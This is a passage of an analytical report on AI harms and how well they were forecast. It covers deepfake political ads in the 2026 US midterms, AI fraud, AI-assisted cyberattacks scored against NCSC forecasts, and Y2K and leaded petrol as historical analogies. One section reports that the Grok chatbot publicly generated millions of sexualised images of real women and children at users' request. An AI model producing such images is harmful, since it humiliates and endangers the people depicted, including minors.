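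Republicans sponsored nearly seven times as many AI advertisements as Democrats. They also spent more on advertising overall, for the first time in more than a decade, but that can't explain a gap this large. More Republican consultants use AI tools. In a survey by the consultants' trade association, 83% of political professionals used AI for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier, and more Republicans than Democrats used it daily. Greenwood suggests that AI appeals to campaigns largely because they work to tight deadlines.

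The best-known target was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. In March the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video in which he appears to stand before a Texas flag and call radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) explains that Talarico never filmed it. Later the group Citizens for Sanity spent six figures on a campaign that included a deepfake of him in a dress, singing a parody of a show tune.

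Only 27% of the 220 advertisements had a disclaimer about AI. In the September count, the 69% without a disclaimer accounted for 78% of the spending, an average of about $550,000 per advertisement, compared with about $350,000 for each labelled one. The real rate of disclosure was probably even lower, because the project found AI advertisements partly by looking for disclaimers, so it would have caught most of the labelled ones and missed some of the others.

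No federal law requires a label on AI-generated political ads, but about 30 states require some kind of disclaimer. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026) blame this patchwork of rules for the many ads that disclose nothing. The Texas House passed a disclosure bill in 2025, but it stalled in the state Senate. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the last 30 days before an election, so the ban didn't cover the Talarico videos released in the spring and early summer. A researcher told PolitiFact that much of the damage would already have happened by the time the ban began.

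The 2026 midterms changed two parts of the argument from 2024. Campaigns now used AI often, and they got around the problem of reach by paying for distribution on television and online. It would have been a serious mistake to conclude from 2024 that campaigns had no use for the technology.

Simon and Altay's point about trust also needs adjusting, because they had in mind fakes by sources that voters don't know or don't trust. A party is a familiar source, and its supporters trust it more than they trust its opponents. Simon and Altay cite an experiment in which repeating Donald Trump's false claims made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely. If party deepfakes work the same way, they would mostly strengthen beliefs among people who were never going to vote for the target. This could still matter if it made those people angrier or more likely to vote.

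### Did the advertisements change votes?

NPR's post-mortem on the midterms, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), describes Talarico, who won his race, as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. After heavy losses across the country, Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertisements.

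That article's title claims more than election results can justify, because a candidate's victory shows only that the deepfake advertisements weren't enough to beat him. Suppose they persuaded one voter in 200 to switch from Talarico to his opponent. That would have cut his margin by one percentage point, and he would still have won if his lead without them was larger than that.

The Republican losses also don't show that the advertisements backfired, even though Republicans paid for most of them. Campaigns spend money attacking opponents who might win, and a party in trouble may be more willing to try something shocking. Texas also had a great deal of other advertising. Over two weeks in September and October, spending on the Senate race reached $96 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), and only 27% of it supported the Democrat.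 The whole Citizens for Sanity campaign cost, at most, about 1% of what advertisers spent on the race in those two weeks.

That campaign's AI advertisements appear to have had a small effect. By 22 June they had gained roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, where an impression is one appearance on a screen. Even if every impression had reached a different Texan voter and persuaded one in 800, the effect Kalla and Broockman estimate for campaign contact, the advertisements would have gained 1,750 votes. They also appeared on X, and news coverage must have shown them to many more people, but most of these extra viewers would have heard at the same time that the video was fake.

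A randomised test would be much better than this arithmetic, but nobody seems to have published one for the AI advertisements of 2026. The nearest evidence is about political advertising in general. Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements from some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. Simon and Altay report that this had no detectable effect on what people knew, how they felt about the candidates or whether they voted. An AI advertisement would need to be far more effective than an ordinary one to have a large effect.

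There is some reason to expect the opposite. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a study in which consumers were more likely to prefer advertisements made by people. In a survey, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something he never said. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* argues that growing evidence suggests such advertisements might backfire. That is possible, but neither the study nor the survey measures the effect on votes, and people can disapprove of an attack and still think a little worse of its target.

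The strongest reply to the sceptics is that an effect could be real, matter in a close race and still escape notice. Even a proper experiment would struggle to find it. If researchers divide voters at random into two equal groups and compare how they vote, the number they need in each group is roughly:

voters per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / effect²

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The 0.25 is the variance of the vote when the electorate is evenly split. Detecting an effect of one percentage point (0.01) requires about 39,000 voters in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.13 points, Kalla and Broockman's estimate, requires about 2.3 million. Researchers need fewer if they already know a lot about each voter, but because votes are secret, they must rely on surveys or on results for whole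 areas. They can't detect an effect of either size from an ordinary election, because it has no control group.

This reply is correct, but it supports a much more modest fear than the one people expressed in 2023. AI advertisements may shift a fraction of a percentage point of the vote, but so may leaflets. To show that AI adds something, an experiment would have to compare a deepfake with an ordinary attack advertisement making the same accusation. Campaigns could run that test fairly easily by showing different versions in different areas, but they have little reason to publish the results.

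Deepfakes have also become more realistic since 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan didn't expect this to make AI disinformation much more effective, because crude fakes already worked on people who wanted to believe them. Simon and Altay agree that source and message matter more than picture quality. That seems right for partisans, but it is less clear for a voter with no strong preference who sees a convincing, unlabeled video of a candidate she has barely heard of during an advertising break. Such voters are rare in presidential elections and more common further down the ballot, so local races are a sensible place to look for an effect.

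The campaigns' spending is weak evidence that they found such an effect, just as advertisers' spending was weak evidence that subliminal advertising worked. The campaigns also had a more ordinary reason to spend the money, since AI lets a campaign produce an attack advertisement quickly and without a film crew.

### Harassment and the liar's dividend

A deepfake can do harm without changing any votes. It humiliates the person it shows and may discourage others from standing for office. Sexual deepfakes, which a later section covers, are the worst case. Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly exclude them from their reassurance, along with the liar's dividend, which is the benefit people get from being able to dismiss real evidence against them as AI-generated.

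In the best-known example from 2024, a viral claim held that photographs of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at her plane were fake, because the side of the plane showed no reflection of the crowd. The plane was angled away from the crowd, as the Atlantic Council (2024) explains, and thousands of people were there, including journalists who took their own pictures. The lie was therefore easy to refute. A similar lie about a secret recording with only one source would be much harder to refute, and a lot of political wrongdoing comes to light through such recordings.

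Most of the arguments that deepfakes were harmless in 2024 don't apply to the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. Counting deepfakes can't measure it, because it requires only that the public knows deepfakes exist and thinks they are common. The Daily Beast cites a 2023 New York Times report on the war in Gaza, which found few deepfakes early in the conflict but noted that the mere idea of them was undermining trust in the news. Politicians could deny true stories long before AI, but claiming that a real video was fake was less believable when videos were difficult to fake.

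General suspicion is harmful because most of the news people see is true. Suppose somebody reads 100 stories, 95 true and five false, and believes 70% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. If a frightening report about deepfakes makes her more suspicious of everything, and both rates fall by 10 percentage points, she will on average believe half a false story fewer and wrongly reject 9.5 more true ones. These numbers are invented, but suspicion will add more errors than it prevents whenever true stories greatly outnumber false ones and it falls about equally on both. Since people already tend to doubt true news too much, warnings about election deepfakes could do more harm than the deepfakes unless they help people tell true stories from false ones.

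*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported that by September 2026 experts were worried about the liar's dividend, which lets politicians dismiss genuine evidence as AI. Voters also had better grounds for suspicion than in 2024, because the parties themselves were now broadcasting fabricated footage, mostly without labels. It is reasonable to expect that the liar's dividend grew as a result, but testing this would require records of how often politicians dismiss genuine evidence as AI and how many voters believe them.

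## Sexual deepfakes, impersonation fraud and AI-assisted cyberattacks: harms that grew

*The State of Deepfakes* (2019), a report by the small Amsterdam company Deeptrace, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online that year. Of these, 96% were pornographic, and most had nothing to do with elections. People who say that forecasters worried about the wrong things usually have sexual deepfakes, fraud and cyberattacks in mind. All three have done serious harm, but it is harder to say whether they did more harm than forecasters predicted, because few of the early warnings included a number.

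### Sexual deepfakes

Deeptrace had counted 7,964 videos in December 2018, so the number nearly doubled in seven months. IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reports that every pornographic deepfake Deeptrace found showed a woman. The four biggest websites for them had 134 million views. Henry Ajder, who led the company's research, complained that "the debate is all about the politics or fraud" when pornography was already harming many women (Tech Times, 2019). Danielle Citron, a law professor, warned that such videos could make it difficult for a woman to stay online, keep a job or feel safe (The Next Web, 2019). Citron and Robert Chesney also published a law-review article on deepfakes that year, and its title listed privacy before democracy and national security.

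Deeptrace predicted that the market for these videos would "continue to grow unless decisive action is taken", as quoted in Inquirer's *Porn, politics are key targets in ‘deepfakes’*. Deeptrace didn't say by how much or by when.

Six years later, the harm was much larger. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter real photographs of women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly. According to The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 1.8 million of them sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok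 produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that showed children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

Sampling error barely affects the larger estimate. The Center classed 12,995 images in its sample as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That count gives a margin of error of about 30,000 either side of 3 million. The estimate for children rests on about 100 images, so its range is proportionally wider, at roughly 18,000 to 28,000. Classification errors probably matter more, since the Center used AI to help sort the images. The Center also didn't assess whether the people shown had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, and some users may have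 edited pictures of themselves.

Grok made about 190 sexualised images a minute, so it took less than 80 minutes to match the number of deepfake videos that Deeptrace had found on the entire internet. The comparison is a bit unfair, because an image is easier to make than a video and a picture of somebody in a bikini isn't pornography. But the increase would still be enormous under a much stricter definition.

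That doesn't mean the increase was larger than predicted. Deeptrace's count was doubling about every eight months, and extending that trend to January 2026 would have given about 13 million videos. Seven months of data can't support a forecast six years ahead, but the calculation shows that ordinary extrapolation could have produced numbers in the millions. Specialists got this harm broadly right, while people who treated deepfakes as mainly a political problem missed it.

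None of these counts gives the number of victims. One user can make fifty images of the same classmate, so 1.8 million images may show far fewer women. A survey of randomly chosen people would count victims better, although it would miss those who don't know the images exist.

Lawmakers responded early. In October 2019 California gave people the right to sue anyone who made a pornographic deepfake of them without consent, and Virginia had recently extended its ban on non-consensual pornography to deepfakes, according to Tech Brew (2019). But a victim can sue only if she can find out who made the fake, and by then people have seen it. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish such images and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Platforms had a year to comply with the removal rule, so it didn't yet apply when Grok's users began making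 such images.

X restricted the feature on 14 January, about two weeks after the flood began, although people could reportedly still use the separate Grok app to undress others in images. The company could have imposed the same restrictions before anybody complained. A specialist firm had warned about this harm six years earlier, but almost none of it was prevented until the outcry.

### Fraud

Americans reported losing $20.877 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to PPC Land. The figure comes from the FBI's complaint centre, which for the first time also counted complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364, about 2% of all complaints, and they accounted for $893 million, or about 4% of reported losses.

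The average loss in a complaint that mentioned AI was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average of $21,000. AI may make scams more lucrative, but the mix of crimes could also explain the difference. Investment scams tend to involve large losses, and they accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or 71%, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. They made up only 41% of losses overall.

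The FBI's total for AI-related scams could be too low or too high. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, the FBI counted complaints that "contained references to" AI, so the total depends on what victims noticed and reported. A victim who spent weeks exchanging messages with a chatbot may still believe it was a person. The FBI said the total could be too low, and many fraud victims never file a report. But someone who lost money to a fake company that promised to trade shares with AI might well mention AI, even if the criminals never used any. Even a correct count of scams that used AI would include money that the same criminals would have stolen without it.

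Most of the recent growth in reported losses also came from complaints that didn't mention AI. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if AI-related losses had been zero in 2024, their growth would account for only about a fifth of that increase.

Individual cases are much better evidence that AI can make a fraud work. In 2024 the British engineering firm Arup confirmed that criminals had stolen about $25 million from it. An employee in Hong Kong had transferred the money after joining a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. That one theft was as large as the losses from about 600 average AI-related complaints. But criminals had been posing as bosses and suppliers for years before they could fake a video call. Business email compromise, which usually involves this kind of impersonation, cost Americans $3 billion in 2025, according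 to the FBI.

Forecasters predicted AI-assisted fraud, at least in outline. In October 2019, Fortune (2019) reported early evidence that scammers were using deepfakes to defraud businesses. Neither that warning nor Ajder's remark about fraud as a near-term threat included an amount, so it isn't possible to say that AI fraud exceeded what they predicted. The FBI's figures don't show how fast it has grown either, because 2025 is the first year with a count. The predicted harm did arrive, but nobody knows its size to within a factor of several.

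### Forecasts of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, made forecasts that are much easier to score. Its analysts use a government scale on which "almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" means 80% to 90% and "unlikely" means 25% to 35%. This solves the problem that Kent found with "a serious possibility".

The NCSC published its first assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, in January 2024 and its second, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025. The table compares their main forecasts with the evidence available by early December 2026.

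| Forecast | Made in | Stated likelihood | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years | January 2024 | Almost certain | Probably true, but the obvious rise came about eight months after the deadline |
| AI will make attacks more frequent and intense by 2027 | May 2025 | Almost certain | Happened |
| AI will improve existing methods rather than create new kinds of attack | May 2025 | Highly likely | Correct so far |
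| AI tools will give a wider range of people the ability to break into systems | May 2025 | Highly likely | Happened |
| Somebody will develop fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027 | May 2025 | Unlikely | Close, but people still choose the targets |

On 24 November 2026, the UK's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using AI agents to run software designed for testing an organisation's own security, which made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the agency judged that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

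The score for the first forecast depends on what counts as an increase. Murray and colleagues cite cases from 2025 in which AI gave attackers meaningful help, so AI probably did raise the number of attacks somewhat before January 2026. If any increase counts, the 95% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0025, which is nearly perfect. If the forecast meant a surge that officials could see, it had not come true by the deadline and gets 0.90, which is close to the worst possible score. The forecast can be scored either way because the NCSC gave a probability and a date but didn't say how large the increase would be.

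Other forecasts from 2026 got the timing right. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Software makers were fixing weaknesses at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by 22 September, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). Officials were still saying much the same on 3 November, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre dated the rise to September. Anyone who judged the June warning in October would have called it too alarming, because the reports hadn't come in yet.

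Japan has the best monthly figures. Companies there must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The figures come from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent leaks through unauthorised access.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
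| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about nine times the spring rate, but the number of separate attacks may have risen by less. When a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same leak. A breach at one cloud provider can also affect many of its customers, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The cumulative total of people affected since April is 260 million, twice Japan's population, because it counts many people more than once. It also leaves out banks and telecoms companies, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

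The commission's figures don't identify which attacks used AI. *Double Trouble* reports only that people think many of them were likely due to AI. The timing supports this, because British officials saw a rise begin in September and the FBI dates a wave of attacks to October. Two or three agencies independently noticing a rise at about the same time is decent evidence, but it doesn't show what share of the 830 used AI.

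The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December, describes campaigns of AI-assisted cyberattacks since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. ("Super intelligence" here means AI. The FBI used the term because of an executive order by the Trump administration, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.) The FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents, so the warning confirms that the attacks are happening but is little help in measuring them.

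In its May 2025 forecast about automation, the NCSC thought advanced attacks would still need skilled people until 2027. By November 2026 the FBI was warning that one freely available tool let people with "minimal technical expertise" carry out complex operations against many targets at once, as reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). People still choose the targets and supervise the tools, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), so the forecast hasn't strictly failed, but the part about skill looks shakier than the part about human involvement. An NCSC analyst could reply that attacks on old, familiar weaknesses aren't "advanced", a word the assessment doesn't define.

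Officials used to predict a quite different kind of attack. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then the US defense secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a single attack on the United States by a capable enemy that would destroy property and kill people. The agencies in 2026 described large numbers of intruders, many of them not very skilled, stealing data from organisations that had neglected basic security. A country that prepared only for the attack Panetta imagined would have spent its money protecting power stations and dams while hackers broke into retailers and restaurant chains.

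Panetta gave no date, but the NCSC has since made a similar forecast that can be scored. It thinks criminals are highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks up an organisation's data until it pays. If no such attack has happened by then, a forecast of 85% will earn a Brier score of 0.72.

### Why cheaper labour made these harms grow

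Election deepfakes and psychographic advertising only matter if they change many people's minds, and fooling 500 voters usually doesn't change the result. Fraud harms each person it fools, regardless of how many others fall for it. A sexual deepfake can also harm a single victim, and it doesn't have to fool anyone. A woman whose colleagues see a fake nude picture of her is harmed even if they know it's fake.

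People also wanted to do these things long before AI. Fraud and hacking were already established businesses, and the 134 million views Deeptrace counted show that demand for sexual deepfakes was high by 2019. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Before AI, it was mostly the labour that held people back, because somebody had to spend an evening editing a picture, weeks talking to a victim, or days searching a company's systems for a mistake.

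A simple calculation shows why cheaper labour can matter so much. An attack is worth attempting if:

chance of success × gain from success > cost of the attempt

Suppose a successful scam earns $2,000 and each attempt takes $100 worth of time. A criminal will approach only people with at least a 5% chance of falling for it. If AI cuts the cost to $2, a 0.1% chance is enough. Far more people are now worth targeting, though the scam is no more convincing. In the product from the start of this report, the number of attempts rises steeply even though the effect per exposure stays the same or falls.

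This also explains how the NCSC could find nothing new in attacks that had become much more common. A small company with an old, unfixed weakness used to be fairly safe because skilled hackers had limited time and wouldn't bother to look for it.

Older tools could have produced any one of Grok's 1.8 million sexualised images of women, but not all of them. At $300 each, roughly what a hand-made political fake cost in 2024, the images would have cost $540 million in total, and almost nobody would have paid for them.

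Investment scams fit this explanation badly. They should be close to an ideal case, because one victim is enough, the demand is old, and the criminal may have to talk to each victim for weeks, which chatbots can do cheaply. Yet Americans reported losing $8.6 billion to investment scams in 2025, and only $632 million of that, or about 7%, was linked to AI.

Undercounting could explain this, since victims don't notice a good chatbot. Or labour may not have been scarce. Criminal gangs in South-East Asia have held large numbers of trafficked workers in compounds and forced them to run such scams, and replacing unpaid workers with chatbots saves little money. Or the difficult part may be moving large sums past banks and police, which extra conversations with victims wouldn't make much easier. If undercounting is the answer, investigators who seize the criminals' computers should find far more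 AI use than victims report. If the bottleneck is moving the money, losses should respond more to stricter bank checks than to better models.

Sexual deepfakes are a smaller problem for the explanation. Some sellers charged as little as $3 for a video in 2019, according to Tech Times, so labour was cheap well before Grok. But most tools then needed about 250 pictures of the victim, so the easy targets were celebrities and others with many pictures online. Users also had to find a seller. Grok could work from a photograph that a woman had just posted, on the same website and in front of the same audience. It mainly made victims and viewers easier to reach.

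The explanation is also a poor guide to timing. Criminals had access to capable chatbots for more than three years before cyberattacks surged in autumn 2026. It seems that AI had to become good enough to carry out most of an intrusion by itself before attempts took much less labour, and then free tools spread the ability within weeks. Removing those tools achieved little. The developer of the best-known one withdrew it in October, but ThreatRoundup reports that 7,596 of the 8,427 installations visible on the internet between June and November first appeared after that. (Some belonged to researchers and security testers.) A forecaster who had correctly identified labour as the scarce input in 2023 would still have needed a separate estimate of when AI could replace it.

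## The year 2000 bug and leaded petrol: what an absence of visible harm shows

A year with few reported cyberattacks is harder to interpret than a surge, because people may have prevented the harm or failed to measure it. After a huge repair effort, computers mostly kept working on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had never been real. Oil companies sold leaded petrol for half a century to drivers who saw no sign that it was hurting anyone, even though it was lowering the intelligence of a generation of American children.

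### The date fault and the predictions

In the 1960s computer storage was so expensive that programmers recorded years with two digits, such as "65" for 1965. They didn't expect their programs to last until 2000, when many would read "00" as 1900. People called this fault the millennium bug, or Y2K. A child born in 1995 turned five in 2000, but a program using two digits would calculate the child's age as 00 − 95 = −95. Martyn Thomas, who had led the accountancy firm Deloitte's international work on the bug, reports in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that the payroll software at Berlin's German Opera made roughly this mistake when it treated a child born in 1995 as 95 years old and denied the parents a family subsidy.

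The year 2000 bug worried people more than ordinary software errors because it could hit many unrelated systems on the same day, including the small computers embedded in lifts, power stations and medical equipment. Senator Robert Bennett chaired the US Senate's committee on the problem. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes him as saying in June 1998 that he didn't know whether it would be "a bump in the road" or cause a worldwide recession, a range that covered almost every outcome.

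Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, gave numbers. In July 1998 he put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain, such as a power cut lasting over two days, at about 5%. He gave 15% to lesser disruption, 60% to indirect disruption from business failures overseas, and 20% to no measurable economic damage at all, as recorded by Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*. The last of these came closest to what happened. His 5% earns a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0025, and his 60% a mediocre 0.36. (He had also bought a secluded house with a wood stove and a well, partly in case of unrest. By December 1999 the well had broken and he wasn't sure he could be bothered to fix it.)

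Official forecasts also became less alarming as the date approached. In December 1999, Scoop's *Y2K Will Have Only 'Moderate' Impact* reported that the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a clearing house created under the United Nations, expected most critical systems to work about as well as usual.

Nobody knows exactly what the repairs cost. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion. The most quoted worldwide figure, $500 billion, came from a Newsweek journalist, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The market research company IDC estimated $320 billion.

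Some computers did fail. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down, and a video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250, as if the customer had rented a film for 100 years. A botched repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2017) reports that 80% of the failures discussed at a conference in late January 2000 were insignificant and 4% caused significant interruptions.

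In the most serious failure that Thomas describes, software in nine British hospitals miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth, and more than 150 women received wrong test results. Women at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests. The fault was discovered only because a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

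### Was the money well spent?

The Senate committee judged that the spending was necessary. Its best evidence comes from tests on unrepaired systems. Thomas describes a Swedish nuclear utility that set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. Chrysler tried the same thing at a car plant in 1997, and the security system wouldn't let anybody in or out. These tests are much more informative than the smooth outcome, because they show what would have happened without repairs.

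But the committee also reported evidence against the worst fears. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail. By the end of 1999, testing suggested a rate of 0.001%, which is 2,000 to 3,000 times lower. Repairs are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Many of the predicted "failures" would also have been harmless. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) explained that, in equipment with embedded chips, "failure" often meant incorrect management information, not an interruption of service.

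The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on the year 2000 bug was wasted. He would have repaired the few systems that had to run continuously and dealt with the rest when they failed, an approach known as "fix on failure". Small firms and schools that had done little to prepare had few problems when they reopened in January, as did countries that had started late, such as Italy. Quiggin thinks the evidence was decisive by mid-1999. Consultants had expected about a third of failures to happen that year, as many organisations entered their 2000 financial year, yet nobody reported a critical failure.

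IDC's estimate of the waste was much lower. It blamed hype for $70 billion of spending, Chris Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald. That is about a fifth of IDC's worldwide total.

Everyone in this dispute had something at stake. The committee was reviewing a campaign it had helped to run, Thomas had sold repair services, and Quiggin had predicted in print that the bug might never cause trouble. The amount spent doesn't settle how large the threat was either, because managers had good reason to spend heavily even on a small one. Quiggin points out that they risked blame and lawsuits if they skipped repairs and something broke, but if they overspent and nothing broke, they could credit the spending.

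### Comparing places that prepared with places that didn't

The obvious way to identify a self-defeating warning, like the one about the ozone layer, is to compare places that acted with places that didn't:

share of harm prevented = 1 − (harm with mitigation / harm without it)

Suppose countries A and B would each have had 100 serious computer failures without repairs. A repairs 90% of its faulty systems and has 10 failures. If B repairs nothing, it has 100, and comparing the two countries correctly shows that A's repairs prevented 90% of its failures. But software companies may send B the corrected programs they wrote for A, and multinational companies may fix B's power stations. B would then have fewer than 100 failures, and an observer who thought nothing had been repaired there would underestimate what repairs achieved.

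| Faulty systems actually repaired in B | Failures in A | Failures in B | Share apparently prevented in A | Share really prevented in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 10 | 20 | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 0% | 90% |

Italy may have been a case like the one in the table's bottom row. The country appointed a year 2000 coordinator only in late 1998, and he had no office, staff or budget for several months. When he began checking with key utilities, they told him they had already fixed the problem. According to Umpleby, multinational companies had been working with the utilities and apparently hadn't told the government.

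Late repairs were also cheaper. In 1996 repairing business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code, but automated tools later cut this to a few cents. At three cents a line, a 500,000-line program would cost $15,000 to repair, compared with at least $500,000 in 1996. Low spending is therefore weak evidence that a country repaired little. Thomas quotes estimates that in 1999 Italy spent $97 per telephone line (a rough stand-in for the number of computer systems) and the United States $195. The United States had also spent heavily before 1999, and its estimated total of $100 billion comes to about $580 per telephone line. Italy probably spent far less overall, but it did make some repairs.

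Quiggin reasonably replies that if Italy could copy other countries' work, Australia could have waited and done the same. Any single country might well have saved money this way, although somebody had to write the tools first. Quiggin also objects that copying could not have helped if every device needed its own check. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, the early starters had discovered that serious risks were confined to a few kinds of equipment, so the late starters could ignore the rest. That answers the objection, but it also implies that people had greatly exaggerated the danger from embedded chips.

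Anderson avoided comparing countries by studying one university. Cambridge surveyed its systems across more than a hundred departments, institutes and colleges, and he considered what would have happened if people had ignored the faults until January 2000. He found no fault that would have seriously disrupted the university. If an electronic door system failed, for example, somebody could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. He concluded that small business owners who did nothing were probably acting rationally. However, he excluded expensive equipment such as scanners because the manufacturers had supplied corrections anyway, so the safety of doing nothing depended partly on suppliers' work.

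The large central systems were different. Anderson had once worked for a bank whose new accounting software would have started failing in 1999, first on 180-day deposits and eventually on ordinary current accounts. The bank spent a fortune fixing it. It seems likely that repairs like this prevented serious harm, while the fears about embedded chips and small firms were mostly false alarms. Nobody has measured how much of the predicted harm was prevented and how much would never have happened. Quiggin observes in *Y2K*, 25 years later, that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

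### Leaded petrol and the demand for proof

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors discovered that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol made engines run more quietly and powerfully, as The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* recounts. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. Most of what follows comes from Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*. In October 1922 a chemistry professor, William Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" and predicted that lead dust would linger over busy streets. An official at the Service proposed experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and recommended relying on industry for data. Thomas Midgley, one of the discoverers, then admitted that nobody had collected any experimental data, but he and his employers were confident that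 the average street would have too little lead to detect.

General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to investigate leaded petrol, on the condition that the bureau gave the press no progress reports. By June 1924 the company had won the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors had helped create to sell the additive, obtained the right to approve them. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in internal letters in case a newspaper got hold of one.

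In late October 1924, five workers died at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey that processed tetraethyl lead. Another 35 of the 49 workers there suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines announced that it had found no danger to the public. New York City and many other places banned leaded petrol anyway.

The bureau's conclusion had some basis, since the workers had handled a concentrated poison and the public would breathe a very dilute one. But its researchers were looking for lead poisoning in animals, which would tell them little about slight damage to children over many years. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson complained that the experiments were unsuited to the real question. Others defended the bureau while hiding their interests. Emery Hayhurst, a respected specialist in industrial health, was secretly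 a paid consultant to Ethyl when he wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* that cited reports of "complete safety".

In April 1925 Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that leaded petrol would be almost everywhere before the public and government noticed (quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). He gave no date or number of victims, but he was right about how the harm would escape attention. The government and the industry therefore failed to forecast a harm that at least one person had foreseen.

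At a Public Health Service conference on 20 May 1925, Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, argued that officials should not give up such a useful product on the basis of opinions, and that critics should first prove actual harm. This became known as Kehoe's rule. It rewards a company for not looking for harm, because a harm that nobody measures can never be proved. A committee appointed after the conference found no good grounds for a ban and called for more research. The industry then financed much of that research, including Kehoe's own laboratory. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, fifty years passed before challenges from scientists, courts or regulators had any influence. By the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, virtually every country was adding lead to its fuel.

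### How researchers found the harm

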